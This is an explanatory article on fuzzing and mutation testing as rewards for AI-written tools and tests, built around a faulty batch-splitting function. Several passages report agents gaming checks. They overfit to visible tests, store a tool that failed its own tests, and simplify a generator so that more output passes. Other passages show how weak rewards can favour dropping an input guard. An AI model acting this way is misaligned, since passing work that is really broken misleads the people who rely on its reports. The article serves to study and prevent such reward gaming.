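# Fuzzing and mutation testing as rewards for programs and tests written by AI agents

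## What fuzzing and mutation testing measure in an agent's work

Fuzzing and mutation testing help show how far a program and its tests can be trusted. A fuzzer generates many inputs, runs a target program on each and records the failures. Mutation testing evaluates the tests by making copies of a program, each with one small deliberate fault, and counting how many copies make at least one test fail. Software engineers have used both techniques for decades. A newer use is in training language models to write code, where a score from fuzzing can serve as a reward for the programs a model writes, and a score from mutation testing as a reward for its tests.

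Rewards from fuzzing and mutation testing matter most for AI agents, which are language models that repeatedly run commands, read the results and decide what to run next. Many agents now write small programs for their own later use. Here, a tool is a function, script or service that an agent writes for itself or others to call. Unlike a wrong answer to a single question, a faulty tool stays in the library and causes errors in later tasks too.

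### Agents that write tools and tests

*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual cycle, which begins when a task needs a capability that the agent's library lacks. The agent writes and documents the missing code, tests and refines it, and stores it for reuse. *SkillWeaver* (2025) is an early example for web browsing. Its agent writes functions that operate a website, then tests them by running them. If a function takes extra parameters, the language model makes up values for them to use as test cases.

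Amazon has a system of this kind in production. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu et al., 2026) describes an agent that diagnoses alarms at the loading docks of a fulfillment center. It follows a written procedure with 44 decision points, each a check on the site's data, such as whether a metric has crossed a threshold. The earlier agent wrote new query code for every decision point each time an alarm occurred. Now a model writes one tool per decision point in advance. The pipeline runs each candidate tool on a set of labelled cases, and the model has up to three rounds to repair the tool if its output disagrees with the labels. The agent has since used these tools on more than 5,000 production alarms. On 1,500 historical alarms, they cut the error rate of one of the two deployed models from 1.7% to 0.8%.

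About 94.5% of tool-making attempts produced a tool that was right on every held-out case, and four of the 44 decision points accounted for almost all of the failures. Three of the four had edge cases, such as negative denominators and missing values, that neither the procedure nor the labels covered. The repair loop never received a failing case to fix. In trial runs with a different model, adding labelled cases of the missing kinds raised the share of fully correct tools to 96.6%, and also clarifying an ambiguous instruction raised it to 99.9%.

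Amazon had subject-matter experts to specify the labels, but most agents have no such experts and depend on tests that a model writes. *CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) splits the work between two sessions. The first writes a "skill", which is a bundle of instructions, scripts and reference material. The second writes tests from the task's instructions, inputs and outputs, without access to the skill's source or the first session's reasoning. Once the skill passes those tests, it faces a hidden test that returns only pass or fail. If the skill fails, the second session writes stricter tests.

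When not told whether to write tests, models differ widely in how much they test. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared six models from late 2025 on the same 500 real bug reports. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4% of them and MiniMax M2 for 98.6%, yet GPT-5.2 solved more (71.8% against 61.0%). In the five models that wrote enough tests to compare, statements that print a value outnumbered assertions, which are statements that fail unless some condition holds. Printing a value checks nothing unless something reads the output. Prompts that encouraged or discouraged test writing changed the number of solved reports by at most 13 out of 500. These models seem to have used test files mostly to see what the code did, which is a reasonable way to debug but leaves few checks that would catch a later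 mistake.

### A small tool and a weak test

One small tool is enough to show the difficulty. The function `split_batches(items, size)` returns consecutive batches of at most `size` items, and it must raise `ValueError` when `size` is below 1. That is its whole contract. The reference program, the implementation that everyone takes as correct, is short:

```python
def split_batches(items, size):
    if size < 1:
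        raise ValueError("size must be at least 1")
    return [items[i:i+size] for i in range(0, len(items), size)]
```

Without the guard in the first two lines, a size of 0 would still raise `ValueError`, because Python's `range` rejects a step of zero. But a size of −1 would return an empty list instead of raising an error, so the caller would lose its data.

Now suppose an agent keeps the guard but writes the last line like this:

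```python
    return [items[k*size:(k+1)*size] for k in range(len(items)//size)]
```

The integer division counts only the full batches, so the function drops the last partial one. Five items in batches of two come back as two batches, and the fifth item is gone. Suppose also that the task supplies one visible test, with four items and a size of 2:

```python
assert split_batches([1, 2, 3, 4], 2) == [[1, 2], [3, 4]]
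```

The faulty version passes. Four is a multiple of two, and there is no partial batch to drop.

A training reward of "it runs and passes the test" would therefore give full marks to a program that loses data. This error is a false acceptance, in which a test suite passes a wrong program. In a false rejection, the suite fails a correct one. The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, point out that both errors damage training, since false acceptances reinforce wrong behavior and false rejections penalize correct behavior. The issue is broad because Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, found that compiling and passing tests is the standard primary reward wherever generated code can run.

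In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) saved the source of 222 tools that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had written while working through sequences of tasks. They then ran each tool on 10 to 22 inputs that the agent had never seen, all for the capability the tool was meant to provide. Of the 222 tools, 215 (96.8%) got none of the inputs right. Hand-written reference programs passed all the hidden tests, and the same model wrote one record validator that passed its full set in each of three runs. Nothing had flagged the bad tools during the sessions because the checker scored only the answer to the current task, which needed a single call on an input much like the one the agent could see when it wrote the tool.

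The 96.8% comes from one small model on tasks built around unfamiliar data formats, so it should not be read as a general rate. The model was also struggling in those sessions, which passed only about a third of their graded tasks. A failure in a trial with the larger Claude Sonnet is harder to attribute to a weak model. The agent wrote a decoder and a test file for it, and the session as a whole scored 0.95 on task success, but the decoder failed all twelve hidden inputs. The decoder had scored only 0.50 on the agent's own tests and was evidently still added to the library.

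Newer evidence supports this. *AgentSWE* (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents to a stated requirement, then tested the results on unseen cases. The builders tended to fit the visible cases, and on tasks that asked for an improvement, none closed more than 5% of the remaining gap to the target on average. A review of the agent's actions in the Qwen Team's own training runs found overfitting to visible tests in 30% of attempts. Those attempts resolved their tasks less often than average (51.6% against 60.0%). *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) notes that when a tool passes generated tests, the pass may show only that a function does not fail as soon as it runs.

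### How a reward trains a model

A reward is a number that scores one complete attempt at a task, or rollout. In reinforcement learning, the model produces rollouts, and the training code scores them and updates the model's weights to make the tokens of high-scoring rollouts more probable and those of low-scoring rollouts less probable. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal as maximizing the average reward over all possible rollouts, with each rollout weighted by the probability that the current model produces it.

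The practical question is what counts as a high score. A survival rate of 0.6 might be excellent on a hard task and poor on an easy one. Older methods train a second network to predict the expected score, and that network is typically about as large as the model itself. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without it. The model makes several rollouts of the same task (64 in the original experiments), and each receives an advantage:

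advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A rollout that scores above the group's average gets a positive advantage and becomes more likely, while one that scores below it becomes less likely. Two other terms limit how far a single update can move the model and keep it close to a reference copy. GRPO applies the same advantage to every token of a rollout, so if the agent writes the faulty `split_batches`, the update makes the correct guard less likely along with the faulty last line. Training distinguishes the two only over many rollouts, some of which combine the guard with a correct last line.

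Suppose three of the four rollouts in a group produce a correct program and the fourth produces the faulty version. All four pass the single visible test and earn a reward of 1, so the mean is 1 and every advantage is 0. *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) treats such groups as wasted rollouts, since identical rewards leave no gradient to learn from. The weak test therefore removes the training signal altogether, and the model remains as likely to drop the last batch as before.

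### One score for the program and one for its tests

The program's score is its survival rate, the share of fuzzed inputs on which it shows no failure. This rate depends on the choice of input distribution and oracle. The input distribution is which inputs the fuzzer can produce and how often it produces each. The oracle is whatever decides whether the program's behavior on an input is right. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the code that feeds generated data to a program still needs a separate failure detector. For `split_batches`, the oracle can compare each output with the reference program's.

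Suppose the fuzzer draws list lengths from 0 to 9 and sizes from 1 to 5, with all 50 combinations equally likely. The faulty version is right only when the length is a multiple of the size, which holds for 24 of the 50 combinations, so its expected survival rate is 0.48. The group of four now has rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0.48. The three correct programs each get an advantage of about +0.58 and the faulty one gets about −1.73, so training can begin to separate them. Because of the division by the standard deviation, a program that failed on only 1% of inputs would also have received −1.73 in a group with three correct programs. Shen and colleagues note that this step removes the scale of the reward. The score also depends on the input distribution, so a fuzzer that always drew a size of 1 would give the faulty version a score of 1.00.

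No fuzzer reads the agent's tests, however it chooses its inputs. An agent could submit a test file with no assertions, or no test file at all, and its survival rate would not change. This matters because the fuzzer and the reference program usually exist only in training. When the agent rewrites a tool after deployment, its own tests may be the only check on the new version.

Mutation testing scores those tests. A mutant is a copy of a program with one fault injected by a fixed edit rule or a language model. A test kills a mutant when it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that at least one test in the suite kills. The faulty `split_batches` can serve as a mutant of the reference program. The visible test with four items passes on both, so it does not kill the mutant. A test with five items and a size of 2 checks for three batches.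 The mutant returns two, so this test kills it.

Capable models still write tests that fail this kind of check. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) used a very crude mutant in its 90 test-writing tasks, replacing the code under test with a stub that does nothing. In one task, the stub made a mail-handling function always return 0. GPT-5.4 tested a mailbox where every message was already read, and asserted that the function returned 0 and that two messages remained. The stub passes both assertions. The reference solution used unread messages, which a working function marks as read and the stub leaves unchanged. Raghavendra and colleagues repeatedly found this pattern among the top models' failures, with many tests that had weak assertions and mostly covered the ordinary path through the code. The equivalent for `split_batches` would be a test that an empty list gives an empty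 list, which a stub returning `[]` passes.

A program can still be wrong when its tests have a high mutation score. An agent that has written the faulty version might run it on five items, see `[[1, 2], [3, 4]]`, and copy that output into a test as the expected result. The test passes on the agent's program and can kill many of its mutants, but it fails on the reference program and would also fail if someone later repaired the function. Liang and colleagues give a similar case, in which a sorting function must leave its input unchanged and a test copied from an implementation that sorts in place preserves the violation.

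The remedy depends on whether the training task supplies a reference program. If it does, the reference serves as the original, and the copied test fails on it before any mutants are run, so the test earns no reward. Otherwise the agent's own program is the original, and the mutation score measures how closely the tests fit that program, including its faults. A separate score is then needed to measure whether the program is correct.

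## How fuzzers generate inputs for a program

Fuzzing can supply that separate score. There are several ways to make the inputs, and most practical systems combine two or three of them.

### Random inputs from types

The simplest fuzzer needs only the types of the arguments. It builds each argument through random choices. For an integer it draws a number, and for a list it repeatedly chooses whether to add another item or stop. The odds of these choices strongly affect which inputs it produces. *Tuning Random Generators* (Tjoa, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a list generator that is equally likely to stop or continue at each step. Half of its lists are empty, and a quarter have one item.

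With batch sizes still spread evenly from 1 to 5, this generator would raise the expected survival rate of the faulty `split_batches` from 0.48 to about 0.66. The program still has the same bug, but an empty list has no partial batch for it to drop.

Developers can set the odds by hand, but this is hard for nested data because each choice affects how often later ones arise. Tjoa and colleagues tune the odds automatically to meet a stated goal, such as producing inputs that are both legal and varied. One of their generators wrote small programs in a typed language. Before tuning, 66% of its programs had type errors and another 25% were simple Boolean expressions. After tuning, programs with type errors made up no more than 0.5% of the output, and neither did programs of any single type. Across their benchmarks, tuned generators found bugs 3.1 to 7.4 times faster.

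### Mutation and the coverage-guided loop

Some programs read files or messages in a format that would take a long time to describe, but examples are easy to find. A mutation-based fuzzer starts from such examples, called seeds, and makes small random changes to them, such as flipping a bit, replacing a byte, or inserting or deleting a block.

Coverage guidance adds a memory to this process. The fuzzer records which branches of the program each run takes, and keeps a changed input if it reaches a branch that no earlier input reached. Vikram and Padhye (2026), in *Fuzzing with Agents?*, describe the standard loop, which looks like this:

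```
pool = seeds
repeat until the time limit or input limit:
    seed = pick one input from pool
    x = copy of seed with a few random changes
    run the program on x and record the branches it takes
    if the run fails: save x as a failing input
    if x takes a branch that no input in pool takes: add x to pool
```

Fuzzers usually pick a seed more often if its changed copies have reached new code before. On a decompressor for BZip2 files, one of Vikram and Padhye's benchmarks, coverage-guided fuzzing reached 229% more branches than random bytes alone, because the seed pool gradually filled with inputs that had the right header and tables.

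The loop helps much less with `split_batches`, because the fault is a wrong number in a line that every ordinary input runs, which branch coverage can't detect. Two inputs are enough to take every branch of the faulty version: four items with a size of 2, and any list with a size of 0. Five items with a size of 2 take no new branch, so the loop doesn't steer the fuzzer towards a partial batch, although the fuzzer may well produce one by chance.

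### Legal inputs and error handling

Random bytes rarely form a legal input. A compiler rejects almost all of them in its first few checks, so the fuzzer mostly tests those checks. Even inputs of the right type are often illegal. Keles, Miao and Lampropoulos (2026), in *Evaluating Shrinking (Experience Report)*, tested a red-black tree, a search tree with strict rules about the color and balance of its nodes. Each of their 58 tasks paired an injected fault with a property that the fault breaks. Generators that made random trees and threw away the illegal ones missed half of the tasks in all three testing libraries. Generators that built each tree by inserting random keys missed only a few, and with one library, QuickCheck, they solved every task within a second.

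Test generators commonly discard illegal inputs. *QuickerCheck* (2024) describes how QuickCheck does this until it has run 100 legal ones. Discarding inputs wastes time and skews the input distribution. For example, large random trees are rarely legal, so the trees that remain are mostly small.

A better arrangement is to put a decoder between the fuzzer and the program. The decoder is a generator that takes its random choices from a string of bytes, so the same bytes always give the same input, and the coverage-guided loop can change the bytes while the program sees only legal inputs. One for `split_batches` could be:

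```python
def generate(data):
    data = data.ljust(11, b"\0")      # pad short strings
    size = 1 + data[0] % 5
    length = data[1] % 10
    return list(data[2:2 + length]), size
```

The bytes 1, 4, 7, 7, 7, 7, 9 decode to a list of four sevens and a size of 2, which the faulty version handles correctly. If the fuzzer changes the second byte to 5, the 9 becomes the list's fifth item and the faulty version drops it. Vikram and Padhye note that the method has a weakness, because a small change to an early byte can restructure the whole input.

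This decoder also never produces a size below 1, so a version of `split_batches` without the guard would have a survival rate of 1.00 despite its fault at negative sizes. The tool's contract is a better guide to which inputs to generate than whether the program accepts them. The input distribution should include a size of −1, for which the contract requires a `ValueError`, but not a size of `"two"`, for which the contract has no rule. If the fuzzer reserved a tenth of its inputs for sizes below 1, for example, a program without the guard would lose up to a tenth of its score.

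### Grammars and schemas

A grammar is a set of rules for building valid text. The fuzzer starts from the top rule and replaces each part with a random choice among its permitted forms until only text remains. For a JSON array, it writes an opening bracket, some values with commas between them, and a closing bracket, then expands each value the same way.

Tools that language models call usually come with a schema, which lists the name and type of each JSON argument. *ToFu* (2026) uses this schema to decode a fuzzer's bytes into arguments. The decoder also fills in nested objects and arrays, and if the schema lists the permitted values for an argument, it picks one of them. The schema for `split_batches` would list an array and an integer. If the schema also set a minimum of 1 for `size`, a generator that followed it would never test the guard.

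Grammars cannot easily express every rule, such as C's requirement that a program declare a variable before using it. A hand-written generator can respect such rules, but writing one is a lot of work. *ELFUZZ* (Chen, Dolan-Gavitt and Lin, 2025) gives the example of Csmith, a generator of C programs with 80,000 lines of code.

### Generators written by a language model

Language models can do much of that work, most directly by writing every input. *FUNFUZZ* (Rodríguez Béjar, Romera Paredes and Hernández-Ramos, 2026) takes this approach for C and C++ compilers, where each input is a whole program. Models tend to fall into repetitive styles when they write many inputs, so FunFuzz runs several separate searches with different starting instructions and moves some of the best programs between them every three hours. It found 119 distinct compiler bugs, and developers confirmed 80 of them.

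That approach keeps a model running for the whole campaign. Another option is to use the model once, at the start. In *Typed Template Fuzzing* (2026), a model annotates the seed files, and ordinary mutation then produces inputs from them. On average, 96% of the mutated inputs are legal. A model can also write the generator itself, which seems the better fit for training because many rollouts of the same task can share one generator.

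*DIFUZZI* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) automates the whole procedure for comparing a candidate program with a reference program. A language model receives the reference, at least one example input and, optionally, a description, and writes a function that decodes raw bytes into inputs. For a binary search, this function makes a sorted list of distinct integers, then either picks the target from the list or draws it independently, so that the target is sometimes missing from the list.

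The generator then has to pass three checks:

1. It compiles and has the required interface.
2. It turns 100 random byte strings into inputs without an exception or a timeout.
3. The reference program returns normally on each of those inputs.

If a check fails, the model gets the error messages and failing examples and repairs the generator. DIFUZZI allows three attempts, and if none succeeds it stops without giving a score. Once a generator passes, DIFUZZI reuses it for every candidate. A coverage-guided fuzzer changes the bytes, runs both programs on each decoded input, and uses the coverage of both to guide further changes. By default the fuzzer stops after 1,000 distinct inputs or 60 seconds. The score is the share of inputs on which the two programs give the same output or both fail.

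Requiring the inputs to be distinct affects the score. Suppose DIFUZZI used the decoder above and the bytes were still uniformly random. Only five distinct inputs have an empty list, one for each size, so at most five of the 1,000 inputs would have one. The faulty `split_batches` is always right on an empty list, so its score would fall from 0.48 to about 0.42.

Dristi and Dwyer tested DIFUZZI on 500 pairs of Python and Java programs from standard coding benchmarks. Half of the pairs contained a reference program and a copy of it with a single edit, and the other half contained a reference program and a separate solution written by a person or a model. As an approximate ground truth, they measured how often the two programs in each pair agreed on the benchmark's own tests. DIFUZZI's scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with that measure, compared with 0.86 for the best of three language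 models that judged the code by reading it. Among the separate solutions that truly differed from the reference, DIFUZZI flagged 92% and the best of the three models flagged 82%. The programs were small and self-contained, and their only effect was their output, much like `split_batches`. DIFUZZI does not yet compare side effects such as file writes.

Its third check can also remove inputs that should raise an exception. If the model's first generator for `split_batches` sometimes gave a size of 0, the reference would raise `ValueError`, and DIFUZZI would send the generator back for repair until it gave only sizes of 1 or more. In the experiments, only 8 of about 459,000 inputs made a reference program fail, so Dristi and Dwyer hardly tested any behavior that ends in an exception. They take the low number of failures as a sign of good generators, which it is for ordinary behavior. Anyone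 using DIFUZZI to score tools would need a second generator for inputs on which the contract requires an error.

A good generator may make the coverage-guided loop unnecessary. Vikram and Padhye had a coding agent write generators for seven Java programs and compared them with human-written ones. Adding coverage guidance to the human-written generators raised branch coverage by 40% on average. For the agent's generators, the average change was between −0.1% and 2.0%, depending on the set-up, and was never statistically significant. The agent's generators also reached significantly more branches than the human-written ones on four of the seven programs. But in three of five runs on a JavaScript compiler, one version of the agent simplified its generator so that more of the generated programs would compile, and coverage fell.

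*SAFuzz* (Yang, Inani and colleagues, 2026) tests programs near the limits of the inputs they must handle, where code from language models often overflows or runs too slowly. A model reads the problem description and the solution, extracts constraints such as a maximum list length of a million, and writes a generator that favors stressful inputs within those constraints. For a recursive solution, these would be inputs that force the deepest recursion. SAFuzz also uses six measures of code complexity and eight risk scores that a model assigns to predict how likely each program is to have a bug. It skips the programs that look safe and divides the fuzzing time among the rest in proportion to their predicted risk.

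The test set had 576 model-written solutions to programming problems, of which 336 were buggy. SAFuzz found 226 of the buggy ones in 141 minutes. Fuzzing every program for an equal time found 245 but took 337 minutes. SAFuzz skipped 231 programs, 33 of them buggy, which explains part of the difference. All the fuzzing methods used the same model-written generators, so the experiment shows the benefit of the time allocation but provides little evidence about the stressful inputs. Half the prompts pushed the model towards a particular kind of bug, so the mix of bugs may not be typical.

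SAFuzz checks for crashes, timeouts, overflows and inconsistent outputs, and the faulty `split_batches` shows none of these. Yang and colleagues ran a unit test generator, then ran SAFuzz on the programs that passed, and the two tools together found 267 buggy programs.

ELFuzz starts with a generator that prints random text and improves it over 50 rounds. In each round, a fairly small language model produces 200 altered generators by joining two, rewriting the end of one, or filling in lines that ELFuzz has deleted. ELFuzz runs them, discards the ones that crash or add nothing, and keeps the ten that together reach the most code. It compares the sets of code that the generators reach, so it can keep a generator with low total coverage if that generator reaches something the others miss. When Chen and colleagues ranked generators by total coverage instead, the final generators reached 6.6%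 to 62.5% less code.

On seven large programs, including the SQLite database and the Python interpreter, ELFuzz's generators always reached more code in ten minutes than rival methods, by up to 434.8%. For the JSON and regular-expression libraries, though, the other methods reached a similar level after 24 hours of ordinary mutation. Evolving a generator took about 20 hours or more per program, so it is probably not worth doing for a tool that takes a few JSON arguments.

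### Shrinking a failing input

Random inputs that trigger a failure often contain parts that are irrelevant to it. Keles and colleagues show one with a tree of 31 nodes, only one of which mattered. Shrinking is the search for a simpler input that still fails. The fuzzer tries smaller variants of the input, switches to one that still fails, and repeats until none of the variants it tries fails. The result is usually a local minimum, so a smaller failing input may still exist.

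Hypothesis, a widely used Python library, combines random generation with shrinking. The user describes the inputs with "strategies" and writes a property that should hold for all of them. For `split_batches`, one such property is that joining the batches gives back the original list:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(st.lists(st.integers()), st.integers(1, 5))
def test_keeps_every_item(items, size):
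    batches = split_batches(items, size)
    assert [x for batch in batches for x in batch] == items
```

The faulty version might first fail on a list of 17 large numbers with a batch size of 5. The smallest failing input is the list `[0]` with a batch size of 2, for which the function returns no batches. An agent or a person can see the problem from that input almost immediately.

Shrinking can also break the rules that make an input legal, for instance by deleting a node that a tree needs. MacIver and Donaldson (2020), in *Test-Case Reduction via Test-Case Generation*, explain how Hypothesis avoids this. It records the random choices the generator made, shrinks that record, and runs the generator again on the shorter record, so every resulting input is one the generator could have produced. Hypothesis prefers shorter records and, among records of equal length, the one that comes first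 in dictionary order. In one example, where the program crashed on unbalanced trees, shrinking cut the record from 25 binary choices to 7.

QuickCheck uses the older method, in which a separate function shrinks the input directly. Keles and colleagues compared QuickCheck with two Haskell libraries that work more like Hypothesis, and found that QuickCheck was usually faster and often got about as close to the smallest failing input. A shorter record also doesn't guarantee a smaller input. In an experiment in *Programmable Property-Based Testing* (2026), a Hypothesis-style shrinker made the input smaller in only 20% of trials.

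The order in which Hypothesis works complicates its use as a training reward. It first tries any user-supplied examples, then failures saved from earlier runs, and only then new random inputs. It stops generating at the first failure, starts to shrink the failing input, and reports a pass or a fail, but calculating a survival rate requires the result on every input. The training code would have to draw a fixed number of inputs from the strategies, count the failures itself, and exclude the shrinking runs. It should also turn off the saved failures, because otherwise a later rollout could be tested on harder inputs than the others in its group.

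## How to tell whether a program has failed on a fuzzed input

A fuzzer can produce thousands of inputs for `split_batches`, but it doesn't supply the correct output for any of them. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* that crashes and memory corruption are bad in any program, but recognizing any other failure depends on knowing what the program is for.

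### Crashes, hangs and memory errors

The simplest oracle runs the program and checks that it finishes. It needs a time limit to catch hangs. For languages such as C, it also needs a sanitizer, which adds checks that stop the compiled program when it reads or writes memory it shouldn't. Without those checks, the program may carry on with corrupted data and show no failure.

The crash oracle misses every wrong answer that a program returns normally. The faulty `split_batches` never crashes, so its survival rate on the 50 combinations of length and size would be 1.00. The oracle also misses the empty list that the version without the guard returns at a size of −1. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent tested ten large programs, including databases and compilers, and most of the bugs it found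 were wrong results. On the two compilers, two specialized fuzzers found 27 crashes and the agent found four, with none in common, so a crash oracle is still worth running alongside the others.

In Python, most crashes are uncaught exceptions, but some exceptions are correct behavior, such as the `ValueError` that `split_batches` must raise for a size below 1. Suppose 5% of the fuzzed inputs have a size of 0 and another 5% have a size of −1. If the oracle counts every exception as a crash, the reference program scores 0.90. The version without the guard scores 0.95, because it raises nothing at −1. Training on this score would teach the model to leave out the guard. A program that caught every error and returned an empty list would score 1.00.

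The oracle therefore has to use the contract to determine which inputs should raise which exception. A `ValueError` at size 0 is a pass, but a `ValueError` at size 3 or a normal return at size −1 is a failure. The type of exception matters too. If the faulty version also lost its guard, its integer division would raise `ZeroDivisionError` at size 0, and a caller that catches only `ValueError` would not catch it.

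*Semantic Voting* (Jiang, Yi and Zhu, 2026) measured how much careless handling of exceptions reduces accuracy in a related task. A model wrote 50 programs for each problem, and a voting rule picked one by comparing their behavior on generated inputs. Some of those inputs lay outside the intended domain, where even a correct program may raise an error. A rule that discarded any program with an error was 19 to 52 percentage points less accurate than the best rule that kept them. The paper's own rule records the exception type as an outcome, but it still favors groups of programs that never raise an exception. If the inputs for `split_batches` included −1 but not 0, it would choose an unguarded program over the correct ones.

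### Comparison with a reference program

A differential oracle runs the candidate and another implementation on the same input and compares their behavior. If the other implementation is a trusted reference, the oracle catches any wrong return value that the inputs expose, which is how the faulty `split_batches` got its survival rate of 0.48. It also catches the missing guard at size −1.

Methods differ on when a program's failure matches the reference's. Dristi and Dwyer's DIFUZZI counts two failures as agreement, so it would accept a `ZeroDivisionError` where the reference raises `ValueError`. Jiang and colleagues compare the type of exception but ignore its message, which can change from run to run.

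When two programs produce different outputs, anyone can rerun the input to confirm it, which is an advantage over asking a language model to judge the code. Dristi and Dwyer asked three models for inputs on which a program and an independently written solution would produce different outputs. The outputs differed for 86% of one model's suggestions and 11% of another's.

A reference can also be stricter than the contract. `split_batches` must return batches of *at most* `size` items. For five items and a size of 4, the reference returns batches of four and one, while a program that evens out its batches returns three and two. Both satisfy the contract, but the oracle rejects the second. If callers rely on full batches, the contract should require them. Otherwise, the oracle should accept either answer.

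### Properties that every output must satisfy

Many tasks have no reference program, and a property-based oracle doesn't need one. Naziri and colleagues define such a test formally. For a program *f*, a precondition *pre* that marks the legal inputs, and a property *P*, the test checks on sampled inputs that

for every input x: if pre(x) holds, then P(x, f(x)) holds.

The property in the Hypothesis test, that joining the batches gives back the list, fails on exactly the 26 combinations where the faulty `split_batches` loses a partial batch, so it gives the same score of 0.48 without a reference. An oracle for the whole contract adds a length check and the rule about exceptions:

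```python
def passes(program, items, size):
    original = list(items)
    try:
        batches = program(items, size)
    except ValueError:
        return size < 1
    except Exception:
        return False
    return (size >= 1
            and [x for b in batches for x in b] == original
            and all(len(b) <= size for b in batches))
```

A real harness would also reject outputs that are not lists of lists.

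The problem with properties is mostly that they are too weak. A program that returns the whole list as one batch passes the join check, and only the length check catches it. A program that puts every item in its own batch passes both, again because the contract allows it. Two more rules, that no batch is empty and that every batch but the last is full, would leave one possible output per input, making the properties as strict as the reference. Few tools have a complete set of properties this short. Naziri and colleagues give the example of a sorting test that checks only that the output is in order, which a program that drops elements will pass. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) describes findings that model-written properties often check only the type of the return value, or assert something that isn't true of the function.

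A test of the join property has found almost the same bug in production code. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, had an agent read 933 Python modules, work out properties from the code and documentation, and test them. One function, in a library for Amazon's cloud functions, splits a dictionary into chunks. The agent checked that the chunks could be recombined into the original and found that the function returned the first chunk over and over. The maintainers merged a fix.

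The agent filed 984 reports. Maaz and colleagues reviewed 50, drawn from the 80% that a model had ranked highest, and judged 56% of them to be valid bugs. The two reviewers often disagreed before settling on a verdict, so even that figure is uncertain. Naziri and colleagues later ran the same agent with a newer model and filed 180 bug reports, of which 44 duplicated reports by other people. Maintainers have confirmed 65 of the other 136, rejected three, and not yet answered the rest. People had chosen which of these reports to file, so the low number of rejections doesn't show that the agent's raw alarms, which a reward would normally use, have become reliable.

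### Metamorphic relations

When it is hard to state any useful property of a single output, a tester can use a metamorphic relation, which connects the outputs for two or more related inputs. For instance, a tester can check that sin(π − x) equals sin(x) without knowing the sine of any number. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) recounts that three researchers proposed the technique in 1998. Its appeal is that one relation can be used to check the program on any number of generated inputs. The fuzzer supplies an input, the oracle derives a second one from it, and the program runs on both.

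The choice of relation matters a lot. The table shows the share of the 50 combinations on which each program satisfies each of three plausible relations for `split_batches` when all items are distinct.

| Change to the input | Expected change in the output | Correct program | Faulty program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put `size` new items at the front | One new batch at the front, the rest unchanged | 1.00 | 1.00 |
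| Append one item | One more item in total across the batches | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Reverse the list | The same batches in reverse order, each reversed | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The relation about the front of the list is true but can't detect the fault, because the faulty program drops the same items both times. Appending an item exposes the fault at every size except 1. The appending relation's score of 0.20 is well below the survival rate of 0.48 because a violation shows only that one of the two outputs is wrong. With four items and a size of 2, the original output is right, and the program drops the appended fifth item.

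The relation about reversal is false. Five items split into batches of two always leave a batch of one at the end, but the relation requires that batch to be at the front when the items are reversed. A correct program and the faulty one each fail on 16 of the 50 combinations, so GRPO would give both an advantage of 0. The relation would hold if the length were always a multiple of the batch size, and Liang and colleagues stress that such conditions are part of what a relation means. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) calls the source of relations the method's perennial weakness, since people guess them or mine them from existing material. If a reference program is available, relations can be checked against it first, which would have caught this error.

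### Agreement among sampled programs

When there is no reference and there are no properties to check, the model can write the program several times. If two of these programs give different outputs for the same input, and only one output can be right, at least one program is wrong.

Valentin and colleagues turn this into a measure called incoherence. Let E be the probability that a sampled program gives the wrong output on a random input, and let I be the probability that two independently sampled programs give different outputs on it. Then

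I ≤ 2E.

When two programs' outputs differ, at least one of them differs from the correct output. The incoherence, which is the probability that the outputs differ, is therefore at most the sum of the two programs' probabilities of being wrong. Each of these probabilities is the error E, so E is at least half the incoherence.

Suppose a quarter of a model's attempts at `split_batches` are the faulty version and the rest are correct. The faulty version fails on 52% of the inputs, so the error E is 0.13. Two samples differ when exactly one is faulty and the input exposes the fault, so the incoherence I is about 0.20. The inequality guarantees an error of at least 0.10, close to the true value. But if every attempt is the faulty version, the error is 0.52 and the incoherence is 0, because all the programs drop the fifth item and their outputs are the same.

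The experiments tested 16 models on two sets of short Python tasks, MBPP and HumanEval. Each model wrote ten programs per task, and a fuzzer ran them on 1,000 inputs. The fuzzer started from the benchmarks' own test inputs so that no model had an advantage on inputs it had written. On average, incoherence was above zero for 69% of the MBPP tasks where the model made errors, and for 66% of those in HumanEval. Ranking the models by incoherence gave nearly the same order as ranking them by correctness, with rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.94.

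For GPT-4o on MBPP, sampling more programs raised the detection rate from 40% with two programs to 72% with ten and 81% with fifty. Increasing the number of inputs from 100 to 10,000 raised it only from 68% to 74%, so the main limit was the variety of programs.

Agreement between a model's programs is much weaker evidence of correctness for the better models, which the averages don't show. On HumanEval, the small Llama 3 8B had a mean error of 21%, which fell to 3% on tasks where its programs all agreed. For Claude 4 Opus, the mean error was 6.3% overall and 6.0% where its programs agreed. Its programs disagreed on only 30% of the tasks with errors. These are 2025 models on easy tasks, but the pattern is what we would expect if a stronger model's remaining mistakes are the ones it makes every time.

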